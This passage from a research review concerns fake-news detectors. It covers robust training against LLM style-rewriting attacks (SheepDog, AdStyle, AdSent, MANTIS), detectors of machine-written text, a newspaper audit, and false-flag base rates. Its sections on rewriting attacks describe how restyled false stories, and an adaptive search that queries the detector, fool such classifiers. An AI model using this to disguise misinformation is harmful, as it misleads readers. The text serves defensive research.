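SheepDog did better in every comparison, with no loss of performance on unaltered articles. Its large gain on unaltered LUN articles is probably due as much to that dataset as to the method.

But the attack still works to some extent. On PolitiFact, SheepDog lost 7.4 points under the first attack, compared with 11.2 for RoBERTa, so the training removed about a third of the loss. On LUN, it removed three-quarters of the loss.

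Wu and colleagues then tested SheepDog with individual components removed. Without the rewritten articles, its score under attack fell from 85.6 to 53.3 on LUN, barely above plain RoBERTa's 52.5, and it also fell to about RoBERTa's level on the other two collections. Without the reasons, it fell by less than a point on each collection. The rewritten articles therefore account for nearly all of SheepDog's advantage over RoBERTa under attack. The reasons may still help a human reviewer see which fault the detector has flagged.

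The kind of rewriting used in training also matters. UDA, an older method, trains BERT on copies of articles translated into another language and back, which changes the wording without targeting a particular style. This raised BERT's score on the attacked LUN articles from 56.4 to 62.2, while SheepDog's training raised it to 80.4.

Wu and colleagues also retrained SheepDog with one fixed pair of tones at a time, one sober and one lurid, instead of choosing tones at random. On LUN, it scored 86.2 and 85.6 when the lurid tone was "sensational", but only 77.4 and 76.8 when it was "emotionally triggering". Changing the sober tone made less than a point of difference. They consider the method stable because every variant beat the best rival detector. But the nine-point gap between the lurid tones suggests that the training helps most when the practice rewrites resemble the attacker's, since "sensational"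 describes a tabloid better than "emotionally triggering" does.

This training helped a general-purpose LLM much less. LLaMA2-13B, briefly fine-tuned on original articles, scored 34.3 on the attacked LUN set. Adding the rewritten articles to its training data raised the score to 42.2, which is still worse than guessing.

*Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2026) builds on SheepDog, keeping its three versions and adding a paragraph of background that GPT-4o wrote about each article. The test articles were rewritten to express joy, anger, sadness or happiness. Averaged over the four emotions, F1 was about 1.0 point higher than SheepDog's on PolitiFact, 0.5 on GossipCop and 1.4 on LUN. Even these small gains depend on a favourable set-up, because GPT-4o wrote the background from the original article, while a detector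 in use would have only the rewritten one.

### Searching for the wording that confuses the detector

SheepDog uses a fixed list of tones, chosen as a guess about what an attacker will do. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, replaced the list with a search for styles. They argued that a fixed list may miss the styles that are hard for a particular detector, and that the detector may memorise the list.

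Their method, AdStyle, runs in rounds. In each round, an LLM is given the rewriting instructions from earlier rounds, with a score for how badly each one confused the detector, and proposes new ones. The system tests every candidate on a small sample of training articles and keeps a few. It rewrites the whole training set with those, then trains the detector on the originals and rewrites together with ordinary cross-entropy. This training changes which instructions confuse the detector, so the next round looks for new ones. Park and colleagues ran ten rounds, keeping three of 30 candidates each time.

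The score for a candidate is

s = |0.5 − AUROC|,

where lower is better, because an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In choosing which candidates to keep, the system also favours those that an LLM judges to have preserved the articles' meaning, and it spreads its choices so that the three don't all push the text in the same direction.

A rewriting that leaves AUROC at 0.9 and one that lowers it to 0.1, where the detector is consistently wrong, both score 0.4. AdStyle therefore ranks them equally, though an attacker would much prefer the second. Park and colleagues chose this score deliberately because they reasoned that a rewriting that reverses the verdicts has probably damaged the content. That may often be true, but the earlier attacks on zero-shot LLMs pushed accuracy well below chance with rewrites that mostly kept the original claims.

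The table shows the AUROC of a plain detector and then of AdStyle, each averaged over the four publisher styles. Constraint is a collection of social media posts about COVID-19.

| Training data used | PolitiFact | GossipCop | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.611 → 0.783 | 0.692 → 0.813 | 0.819 → 0.922 |
| All | 0.855 → 0.940 | 0.845 → 0.872 | 0.874 → 0.972 |

On PolitiFact and GossipCop, the gain is much larger when labelled articles are scarce. Ten percent of the PolitiFact training set is only about 60 articles, so few that a detector could learn to rely on almost any accidental difference between the two classes. With the full training set, AUROC on unaltered PolitiFact articles rose slightly, from 0.936 to 0.946.

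The feedback mattered more than the careful selection. When Park and colleagues picked at random from the LLM's candidates, average AUROC under attack on PolitiFact fell only from 0.940 to 0.930. When they hid the earlier scores from the LLM, AUROC fell to 0.883, losing about two-thirds of the gain over the plain detector.

The search soon moved beyond ordinary journalistic styles, and some of the instructions it settled on asked for macabre, mocking or surreal prose. Park and colleagues think these unusual styles are why the method works. AdStyle's rewrites were about twice as surprising as SheepDog's by the detector's own measure of how predictable a text is, so the detector trained on sentences unlike anything in its earlier training.

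Some evidence suggests that this training also helps against other attacks. When the attacker rewrote articles with Gemini Pro instead of GPT-3.5, AdStyle's average AUROC on PolitiFact was 0.912, compared with 0.831 for the plain detector. AdStyle also outperformed the plain detector when the attacker used summaries (0.942 versus 0.852) or a paraphrasing model trained adversarially on the dataset (0.921 versus 0.831).

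### Taking the tone out before judging

Both methods have to anticipate what an attacker might write. AdSent, by Tahmasebi and colleagues, tries to make the question irrelevant by removing the tone from every article. An LLM first rewrites all the training articles neutrally, and Llama-3.1-8B learns to classify the results. The loss is cross-entropy on the neutral version n(x) alone:

L = −log p(correct label | n(x)).

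New articles go through the same kind of rewriting first, and the detector receives only the neutral text. Angry and cheerful versions of a story should therefore be much alike once rewritten.

This depends on the neutralising step being consistent and leaving the facts unchanged, and Tahmasebi and colleagues checked both. An expert compared ten neutral rewrites with their originals and found no changed facts, though three of ten negative rewrites had changed some, mostly by altering quotations. To test consistency, the researchers neutralised their positive, negative and neutral versions of the PolitiFact test articles. Whichever version was used, an untrained Llama scored within two points of its result on the articles neutralised only once.

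On neutralised PolitiFact articles, AdSent had a macro-F1 of 87.8 and caught 84 percent of the false stories, while the fine-tuned DeBERTa scored 67.0 and caught only 40 percent. On GossipCop, AdSent scored 78.3 and DeBERTa 70.4. AdSent also did well against the publisher attack, which it had not been trained on, scoring between 84.4 and 87.7 on the four PolitiFact sets.

The comparison with DeBERTa favours AdSent because AdSent is a much larger model and, unlike DeBERTa, was trained on neutral rewrites like the test articles. Tahmasebi and colleagues didn't include a Llama trained on the original articles, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from neutralising and how much from using Llama.

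The method takes a lot of computation. A classifier needs one pass through the model to classify an article, but an LLM needs a pass for every token it writes (a token is a word or part of one), so neutralising a 500-word article takes more than 500 passes before classification begins. When *MANTIS* compared the two systems on the Chinese posts from Weibo21, AdSent used 14.0 hours of GPU time and the other system used 0.17, a ratio of 84 to 1. AdSent also needed about twice the memory. A fact-checking desk that looks at a few hundred articles a day could manage that, but a social media platform probably couldn't.

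Other researchers have tried removing the cue in ways that need less computing power or apply more broadly. *FactGuard* (2025) has an LLM extract an article's topic and core content, and includes a smaller distilled model for users who lack the resources to run the full system. Wan and colleagues compared paraphrasing, summarising and neutralising articles, applying each method before training and again before classification. When the planted cue was sentiment, summarising raised BERT's average accuracy from 9.1 to 40.0 percent, and neutralising raised it to 34.9 percent. When the cue was word choice, paraphrasing raised accuracy from 7.0 to 63.4 percent. None of these methods restored the original 78.1 percent. On articles where the planted cue had little effect, the same rewriting lowered BERT's accuracy by about two to four points, perhaps because the LLM had blurred some of the facts.

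### Training on the hardest of six versions

The method in *MANTIS* does all its rewriting before training. GPT-5-mini writes six versions of every article, one for each end of the benchmark's three dimensions, and stores them. GossipCop requires about 38,000 rewrites, but they only have to be made once. The detector, again Llama-3.1-8B, then judges each new article in a single pass, without rewriting it first.

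The objective is a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: the average over articles i of [ λ × ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ) + (1 − λ) × max over v in Vᵢ of ℓ(v, yᵢ) ].

θ stands for the detector's weights, xᵢ is the original article, yᵢ is its label and Vᵢ is its set of six stored versions. The loss ℓ is again cross-entropy, so it is large when the detector is confidently wrong. The inner step selects the version with the highest loss, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower the total loss. λ sets the balance between the original and the highest-loss version, and was 0.75 for PolitiFact and 0.714 for GossipCop.

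Here is one training step for a single false article, with invented numbers.

| Version | Probability given to "fake" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Newsroom style | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Tabloid style | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Neutral emotion | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Intense emotion | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Public-information framing | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Engagement framing | 0.86 | 0.15 |

The detector scores all six versions, and public-information framing has the highest loss. The total loss for this article is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 1.20 = 0.45, and the update changes the detector's weights to reduce it. The other five versions do not affect the update. Once repeated updates bring the framing loss below the newsroom-style loss, training switches to the newsroom-style version.

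Choosing a version at random would waste much of this training, because three of the six versions in the table are easier for the detector to classify than the original.

*MANTIS* tested this by training the same model in several ways. The untrained model and the four trained ones are all Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | PolitiFact: macro-F1 on originals | PolitiFact: union attack success rate | GossipCop: macro-F1 on originals | GossipCop: union attack success rate |
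|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 70.9 | 46.15% | 52.6 | 34.92% |
| Originals only | 93.0 | 11.84% | 77.7 | 9.13% |
| Originals and a random version | 92.6 | 9.83% | 76.9 | 8.95% |
| Hardest version only | 89.3 | 10.39% | 75.2 | 8.73% |
| Originals and the hardest version | 93.5 | 7.51% | 78.6 | 5.06% |

Choosing the hardest version cut the union rate on GossipCop from 8.95 percent to 5.06 percent, or from about 109 overturned correct verdicts to about 63. The difference on PolitiFact is only about two articles, so the argument depends on the GossipCop result. On GossipCop, adding random rewrites hardly helped compared with training on the originals alone.

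In the table, ordinary fine-tuning had a larger effect than robust training. Before any training, rewriting overturned 46 percent of Llama's correct verdicts on PolitiFact. After ordinary fine-tuning on 360 unaltered articles, it overturned 12 percent. Worst-case training then lowered that figure by about four more points.

This result supports the view in one way, since it shows that training can greatly reduce the weakness. It also complicates the explanation, because Llama had trouble with tone before it had trained on any collection of labelled news, skewed or not, and training on labelled news then removed most of that trouble. The result is a reason for caution when comparing a robustly trained Llama with an undefended RoBERTa. On GossipCop, their union rates were 5.06 and 15.65 percent, and a Llama fine-tuned in the ordinary way already closed more than half that gap.

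On PolitiFact, the finished detector scored 93.5 on the original articles and between 90.0 and 92.6 under the three kinds of rewriting. On GossipCop, it scored 78.6 on the originals and between 77.4 and 78.5 under rewriting. Little of the average loss caused by rewriting remained.

### What each method needs from the attacker

All four methods try to make the verdict independent of presentation, but each one counts on the attacker behaving in a certain way.

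| Method | What training asks for | What has to be true of the attacker | Work per article when judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| SheepDog | The same verdict on the original and two rewrites | Writes in a style close to the practice tones | One pass |
| AdStyle | The correct verdict on rewrites that recently confused the detector | Finds nothing much more confusing than the search did | One pass |
| AdSent | The correct verdict on a neutral version | Relies on features that neutralising removes | A full rewrite, then one pass |
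| *MANTIS* | The correct verdict on the original and the hardest of six versions | Keeps to changes that the six versions resemble | One pass |

SheepDog's consistency loss treats sober and lurid rewrites alike, regardless of which is more likely to fool the detector. This is simple and needs no search, but the result depends on whoever chose the tones. AdStyle and *MANTIS* both concentrate on what the detector currently gets wrong. AdStyle can find a style nobody had thought of, while *MANTIS* can only choose from its six stored styles, although it chooses separately for each article. Choosing separately should matter when different articles are vulnerable to different changes, as the GossipCop failures described earlier suggest.

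AdSent doesn't require a list of attacks, but it works only if an LLM's neutral rewrite of the article removes the disguise. This is plausible when the disguise is anger or enthusiasm, but less so when it is framing, because a false story presented as useful public information may already be neutral in tone and could remain almost unchanged.

*MANTIS* tested its finished detector on rewrites it had not trained on, the publisher attacks that Wu's group had made with an older LLM. Its training had included other tabloid prose. Macro-F1 on PolitiFact fell from 93.5 to between 87.7 and 88.6 when true stories imitated *The Sun*, and to between 82.0 and 83.0 when they imitated the *National Enquirer*. The largest drop, of more than 11 points, was about what undefended RoBERTa suffered under the same attack, though *MANTIS* started from a higher score. Training on one version of tabloid style evidently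 gave limited protection against another. The method transferred still less well to Chinese. Trained on English celebrity news and tested on Weibo21, it scored 61 on the original posts, where guessing would score about 50.

The methods also assume that an article's label still holds after they rewrite it. Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 check whether each article supported the central claim of its sober rewrite, and whether the rewrite supported the central claim of the article. The check passed for 86 to 89 percent of the pairs. If the claim did change in some of the rest, SheepDog was being trained to give the same verdict to two different claims. In the example they print, the sober rewrite of a celebrity story adds "allegedly" to an accusation that the original made outright, and someone might reasonably judge those two sentences differently.

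Rewriting can also introduce new shortcuts, as *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) warned about this kind of training in general. SheepDog and *MANTIS* guard against the most obvious one by rewriting both true and false articles in both directions, so that an LLM's phrasing doesn't mark an article as false, but subtler traces can remain. If an LLM hedges false claims more often than true ones, a detector can learn to look for the hedges, and it will seem robust as long as the test articles come from a similar LLM.

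Finally, the tests of SheepDog, AdSent and *MANTIS* all used rewrites prepared without querying the finished detector. An adversary who could submit articles to the detector could run a search much like AdStyle's, and the detector would not be retrained on the results.

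## The view that machine-written news can be recognised as such

Robust training is meant to make a detector ignore an article's wording. Supporters of origin detection want to know whether a person or a machine wrote the article, and they treat style as evidence rather than a shortcut because people and machines choose words differently. Rewriting a false story with an LLM may even help them, because although a sober tone can hide the story from a veracity detector, the text is now machine-written.

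Recent measurements mostly support the view that software can detect machine-written text that nobody has tried to disguise. Many people doubt this. Owen (2026), in *For now we do live in a world where it is possible*, quotes the writer Brunella Tipismana Urbano, who likens this doubt to denying that we have airplanes, computers or vaccines. The comparison is overstated, and Urbano was writing about literature and claimed only that most machine-written text is detectable for now.

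### Scoring how predictable each word is

An LLM writes by giving a probability to every word that could come next and then picking one, usually one of the likelier ones. People choose less regularly. The simplest origin detectors therefore run a text through a language model and measure how surprising the model finds each word:

average surprise = −(1/N) × sum over the N words of log₂ p(word, given all earlier words).

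A word with a probability of 1/2 adds one bit of surprise, and a word with a probability of 1/1024 adds ten. Here are two endings for a sentence that begins "The council", with invented probabilities.

| Ending | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| approved the budget on Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 10 / 5 = 2.0 bits |
| swallowed the budget on Tuesday | 1/1024 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 20 / 5 = 4.0 bits |

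The first ending looks more like a machine's work, but a hurried reporter could also write it. The main problem with using this score alone is that people also write predictable text, as in weather reports and match results.

GLTR, a tool that Strobelt and Gehrmann released in 2019, colours each word of a text by its rank among a language model's predictions so that a person can judge whether a machine wrote it. A text made up almost entirely of words from the model's top ten predictions appears nearly all green.

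DetectGPT, from 2023, compares a text with slightly altered copies of itself. A machine-written text is already close to the wording the model is most likely to produce, so almost any change makes it more surprising. Changes to a person's text can make it more or less surprising. If small edits raised the average for the "approved" ending from 2.0 to 3.2 bits, but for the "swallowed" ending only from 4.0 to 4.1, DetectGPT would flag the "approved" ending.

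Binoculars, a detector from 2024, corrects for not having the prompt. If someone asks an LLM for a story about a goat that becomes mayor, the story will contain surprising words even though a machine chose them. Binoculars uses two related language models and divides the text's surprise under one model by the surprise that the other model's predictions would cause at the same points. A text that averages 4 bits of surprise scores 0.8 if the expected average is 5, which suggests a machine, and 1.1 if the expected average is 3.6, which suggests a person.

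All three are zero-shot detectors. GPTZero, a commercial detector, also relies on predictability. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it measures how surprising the words are and how much that surprise varies through the text.

### Training on matched texts

The other approach is to train a classifier on texts by people and by machines. As in veracity detection, the classifier can score well just by recognising the topic, for example if the human texts are mostly sports reports and the machine texts mostly health advice. Developers can avoid this by pairing each human text with a machine-written one on the same subject and of similar length, so that the two differ mainly in wording.

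Two more commercial detectors, Pangram and OriginalityAI, are classifiers of this general kind. Pangram's developers also use hard-negative mining. They run the classifier over human writing, collect the pieces it wrongly flags, and retrain it on them. They say this has pushed its false positive rate towards zero.

A trained classifier can pick up patterns that any single predictability score would miss, but they are hard to describe. How well it works also depends on which models' output it was trained on.

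### Grover, the generator that detected itself

One experiment shows how much that second point matters. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes Grover, a news generator trained on 120 gigabytes of news from about 5,000 sites that could write an article to fit a given headline, outlet, date and author. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Even so, when it rewrote articles from propaganda sites, paid raters' average trustworthiness score rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3.

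The researchers then trained several models to separate Grover's articles from human ones, using 5,000 examples of each. On a balanced test set, the largest version of Grover was right 91.6 percent of the time. GPT-2, the best model other than Grover, was right 70.1 percent of the time, and BERT 68.0 percent. This result led to the idea that the best detector of a generator is the generator itself.

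The gap of more than 20 points overstates Grover's advantage, because the largest Grover had over four times as many parameters as the largest rival. At equal size, Grover scored 79.5 percent, about nine points ahead of GPT-2. The generator and the detector also started from two checkpoints of the same training run, which gave the detector about as much information about the generator as it could have.

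Zellers and colleagues traced the advantage to the way a generator picks its words. If it picks freely from all its predictions, it occasionally chooses an odd word, has to continue from there, and drifts further from human writing as the article gets longer. To prevent this, developers often make the generator discard the least likely words at each step and choose only from a top group whose probabilities add up to p. That leaves a trace too. If the model predicts human writing well, a human's next word falls inside the top group with probability p, so the chance that all n words of a human article do so is

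pⁿ.

With p at 0.9, a machine-written passage never leaves the group of likely words, while a 100-word passage by a person has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of staying within it. A detector can therefore recognise machine-written text by its lack of unlikely words, if it can identify which words were excluded. Grover could do that better than BERT because its predictions were nearly the same as the generator's.

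Without that knowledge, detection was much less accurate. When the detector had only a few examples from the largest Grover, its accuracy stayed near 50 percent, and adding articles from a smaller Grover raised it to around 78 percent. Success on news also did not guarantee success on other kinds of text. *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) cites work by Adelani and colleagues in which Grover and GPT-2 could not accurately detect fake reviews.

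Zellers and colleagues concluded that developers should release their generators so that others could build defences. Most leading generators are now closed, but detector companies can still buy all the output they need for training.

### Four detectors on the same texts

The strongest recent evidence comes from *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) by Jabarian and Imas, two University of Chicago researchers who report no financial interest in the result. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and of about the same length. The researchers then ran Pangram, OriginalityAI, GPTZero and a free RoBERTa detector on both the human and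 the machine-written passages.

For each type of text, they chose the cut-off that gave the largest difference between the share of machine passages caught and the share of human passages flagged. These are the results on news.

| Detector | Human articles wrongly flagged | Machine articles missed, lowest to highest of the four LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.08% | 0–0.3% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.3% | 0–1.0% |
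| GPTZero | 1.0% | 0–1.7% |
| RoBERTa | 77.8% | 5.7–14.3% |

The commercial detectors did very well, and far better than the RoBERTa model, which OpenAI had trained to recognise text by GPT-2. On news, that model did worse than chance at ranking machine and human articles. Similarly, Loth and colleagues write that classifiers trained on one generation of LLMs degrade quickly on the next. The failure of a free detector of that age therefore doesn't show that detection in general doesn't work.

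These figures are slightly too favourable, because Jabarian and Imas chose the cut-offs using the same passages they tested on. Pangram's best cut-off, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.002 for restaurant reviews, 0.24 for news and 1.0 for novels. With a cut-off of 0.5 throughout, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages but missed 1.3 to 2.7 percent of the machine-written ones, depending on the LLM.

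The sample also limits the precision of the result. Finding no errors in 1,992 passages is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.15 percent. Only 300 of the human passages were news articles, so even with no errors among them, the rate for news could be as high as 1 percent. Half the human passages came from novels, and an editor can learn little about news from those.

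Users differ in how many false accusations they can tolerate, so Jabarian and Imas propose a policy cap. The user decides what share of human writing a detector may flag, sets the cut-off accordingly, and then compares how much machine text each detector misses. The table shows their results across all types of text, with a fixed cut-off and then with a cap of 0.5 percent.

| Detector | Human text flagged, cut-off 0.5 | Machine text missed, cut-off 0.5 | Machine text missed, 0.5% cap |
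|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.35% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | 0.8–23.0% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% | over 99% |

Pangram missed less under the cap because the cap allowed it about ten false positives, while the fixed cut-off had produced none. GPTZero's 100 percent miss rate mostly reflects how it scores text. Its false positive rate was 0.7 percent at every cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9, so about 14 human passages must have scored near the top of the scale. The rate fell below 0.5 percent only when the cut-off was so high that GPTZero flagged nothing. With a cap of 1 percent, it missed no more than 2.9 percent of any LLM's text.

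A newsroom could set its own cap in a similar way. Articles from its archive that predate ChatGPT were almost certainly written by people, so an editor can run them through the detector and count how many it flags. That count is a better guide than a vendor's average because it is based on the newsroom's own writers and subjects.

Very short texts are harder to classify. On passages under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9 percent of Amazon reviews and 2.5 percent of restaurant reviews, and GPTZero wrongly flagged about 3 percent of each. Jabarian and Imas left out OriginalityAI because it returned an error for some passages that were too short. Pangram also missed 22 percent of the short news passages by Claude Opus 4, and GPTZero missed 44 percent, but these figures seem to represent only two and four misses out of nine passages. We still know little about how well detectors work on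 headlines, captions and brief posts.

In June 2026, Epoch AI tested newer versions of the three commercial detectors on text from newer LLMs: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human texts were 495 passages by 99 authors, all from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and OriginalityAI flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Of 297 passages the LLMs wrote from a simple request, Pangram missed none, OriginalityAI missed one and GPTZero missed two.

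So detectors that their makers keep updating have kept up with several new generations of LLMs. However, the test contained no news. The ranking of the detectors also changed. OriginalityAI had a lower false positive rate than GPTZero in 2025 and a much higher one in 2026, so an editor who relied on the 2025 ranking in 2026 might have chosen badly. Both studies also found that detectors missed more machine text when someone had tried to make it pass as human, which is a separate question from how they handle ordinary text.

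### What readers can do without software

Most readers seem unable to tell machine-written news from human-written news, since Loth and colleagues collected nearly identical authorship ratings for the two. But people had written very few of the texts. If the 2,318 judgments were split in the same proportion as the texts, only around 46 concerned human writing, which is too few to rule out a modest ability to tell them apart.

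The same study contains some signs that experience helps. People who said they were familiar with fake news judged authorship more accurately (correlation 0.35). Accuracy also improved over the first 15 to 20 texts, then declined after about 30 as people tired and increasingly answered "fake". Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, whose work Jabarian and Imas cite, found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing accurately recognise the kind of text it produces. An experienced editor may therefore offer a useful second opinion on a flagged article, but could not read everything a news site receives.

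### An audit of American newspapers

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) later used Pangram to measure how much machine-written text newspapers publish. They ran it on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers had put online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2 percent as AI-generated and another 3.9 percent as mixed, meaning that some parts looked human-written and others machine-written.

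The share was 1.7 percent at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent at smaller ones. Weather had the highest rate of any topic, while war and crime had some of the lowest. The rate was 31 percent for articles in languages other than English, compared with 8 percent for those in English. Machine translation could have caused this difference, so the researchers translated 300 English articles into 12 languages and tested them again. Translation usually lowered the scores, which makes that explanation unlikely, although human translators and other translation systems might produce different results.

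They also examined 44,803 opinion pieces from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Pangram flagged 0.1 percent of those from 2022 and 3.4 percent of those from 2025. Occasional contributors, such as politicians, executives and scientists, wrote most of the flagged pieces. Regular columnists had rates below half a percent.

Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles from different newspapers by hand and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI, so readers would seldom have known about it. They also found at least one fabricated or incorrect claim in 41 of 100 articles labelled AI-generated and in 5 of 100 labelled human.

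These findings depend on Pangram being right, and two of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, which sells it. The best check in the audit uses opinion pieces from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT. Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029, or 0.10 percent. That is low, but a hundred times the 0.001 percent the company reports for news. Flags also rose steadily after ChatGPT appeared and were concentrated among guest writers, which is reassuring because random errors would not follow that pattern.

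GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 98.4 percent of 500 articles that Pangram labelled human-written, but on only 78.4 percent of 500 that Pangram labelled AI-generated. Russell and colleagues think this is mainly because the two detectors handle text that mixes human and AI writing differently. If so, the detectors agree more often on whether a machine was involved than on how much it wrote.

Text that mixes human and machine writing is hard to classify even with a perfect detector. In the *Calexico Chronicle*, the group found an article that Pangram rated as human-written but that contained a machine-written quotation. The reporter may have copied the quotation from an email. An editor could not give a simple yes or no when asked whether a person wrote the article.

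### Machine-written news in circulation

The count of more than 15,000 French AI news sites comes from the journalist Jean-Marc Manach. Jordaan describes how Google Alerts began sending Manach to unfamiliar sites in early 2024, and the journalists named on them turned out not to exist. The sites' articles were translations of real news or AI paraphrases of other people's reporting. Fewer than 300 operators run most such sites, and they make money from advertising by getting articles into Google's recommendations and search results.

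This business depends on producing a great deal of text cheaply. An operator has a reason to invent an author, which takes a minute, but much less reason to spend time disguising the prose of every article. One company in GIJN's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists* hid who wrote its articles but did little to disguise the prose. The company, run by three Australian brothers, bought dozens of real news publications and published thousands of articles under more than 50 author personas. The news site Futurism found that many of the personas had made-up credentials, and that some stories contained contradictions of the kind found in unedited AI text.

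Such carelessness is a reason to think that results on undisguised text apply to much of the text that detectors have to classify. Other operators might take more trouble to disguise their text, such as someone running a political campaign with a few important articles to place.

Individual contributors are a different problem for newsrooms. The Mill, a Manchester news outlet, reports that *Wired* and *Business Insider* ran articles by a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard, who was probably invented. An editor at another publication became suspicious of a pitch from Blanchard after discovering that the Colorado mining town it described did not exist. The editor did not need a detector to find this out, but checking every place and person in every pitch takes time.

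Press Gazette, a British trade publication that investigated the Blanchard case, now sells a tool for such checks. Ponsford (2026), in *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication*, announced the tool, called Made by Humans, in September. By November, Press Gazette was using it on its own articles and describing itself as probably the first news outlet whose work is independently verified as human-made.

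According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Press Gazette says it may be first verified 'human-made' news outlet*, the tool runs several detectors on an article's text and images inside the publishing system. If they raise a warning, an editor has to review the article before overriding the warning, and the system keeps a record. Articles that pass can carry a badge, and articles whose publishers disclose AI help can carry a different one. The launch release, carried by AOP, a British association of online publishers, promotes Pangram 4 as able to distinguish human writing that AI has polished from text that AI wrote outright. That distinction would matter a great deal to journalists who use AI for light editing.

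Requiring a person to review each warning is sensible. The verification is less independent than described, because Press Gazette owns half of the joint venture that makes the tool. The announcement also gave no accuracy figures.

Using several detectors doesn't automatically reduce mistakes. Suppose each of three detectors wrongly flags 0.5 percent of human articles, and their errors are independent. If a warning from any one of them is enough, about 1.5 percent of human articles will be flagged. If all three have to agree, false positives become rare but more machine text gets through.

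### How many flags are wrong

As with fake news, a large share of a detector's flags can be wrong even when its false positive rate is low. In *Scanning for Pangram errors* (veryfineprint), the moderator of an online romance-book community mistakenly takes a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 to mean that a flagged text has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being human. The rate is the share of human texts that the detector flags.

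Suppose an editor screens 10,000 articles with a detector that flags 0.5 percent of human writing and misses 2 percent of machine writing.

| Share of articles that are machine-written | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 980 of 1,000 | 45 of 9,000 | 45 / 1,025 = 4.4% |
| 1% | 98 of 100 | 49.5 of 9,900 | 49.5 / 147.5 = 33.6% |

The detector is the same in both rows. An editor can take a flag quite seriously at a site where a tenth of submissions are machine-written, but if only a hundredth are, humans wrote a third of the flagged submissions.

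Both cases occur in the newspaper audit. Across all the newspapers, Pangram flagged 9.1 percent of articles. If its false positive rate is the 0.10 percent found on old opinion pieces, about 1 flag in 90 is wrong. At the three national papers, it flagged 0.71 percent of news articles, so about 1 flag in 7 would be wrong at the same false positive rate. The 95 percent confidence interval for that rate goes up to 0.23 percent, which would make nearly 1 in 3 of the national papers' flags wrong. If the company's own figure of 0.001 percent is right, almost no flags are wrong. The audit therefore supports a claim about American newspapers as a whole much better than an accusation against a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*. Russell and colleagues say that nobody should treat the results as proof about any individual.

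Johnston's October NPR report, *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), describes editors who use detectors to weed out machine-written submissions, and writers who say they were falsely accused and don't know what triggered the result. Some of the writers fear losing work or their reputation before they can prove the detector wrong.

It is hard for a writer to disprove the charge that a machine wrote an article. An origin detector produces a score, perhaps with some sentences highlighted, and neither side can check it against anything. A plagiarism checker can produce the earlier text that the writer is supposed to have copied, so anyone can compare the two. The writer's best evidence against a detector's score is outside the article, in drafts, notes and recordings of interviews.

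Repeated screening makes a wrong flag more likely for people who write a lot. If a freelancer files 200 articles a year and the detector flags 0.5 percent of human writing at random, the chance of at least one false flag in the year is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 63%.

At a rate of 0.1 percent it is still 18 percent. In practice the errors probably aren't random. A detector that mistakes one of a person's articles for machine writing may well mistake others, so most writers would never be wrongly flagged, while a few would be flagged repeatedly. An editor who treated each new flag as further evidence against such a writer would be counting the same error several times.

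## The view that style cannot show whether a story is true

Even a perfect origin detector couldn't show whether an article was accurate. Some researchers go further and argue that once writers use language models, neither style nor origin can separate true stories from false ones. If they are right, training a detector to ignore style stops it from relying on a bad clue but doesn't give it a better way to identify false stories.

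Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, made this case more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Stylometry is the statistical measurement of writing style. Their argument has three premises:

- People may write differently when they lie.
- A language model writes in the same style whether a statement is true or false.
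- Honest and dishonest writers use the same models.

Bayes' rule makes the reasoning exact. For an article in style s,

odds that it is false, given s = odds before reading it × P(s | false) / P(s | true).

If a model writes true and false stories alike, the last fraction is 1 and the style leaves the odds where they were.

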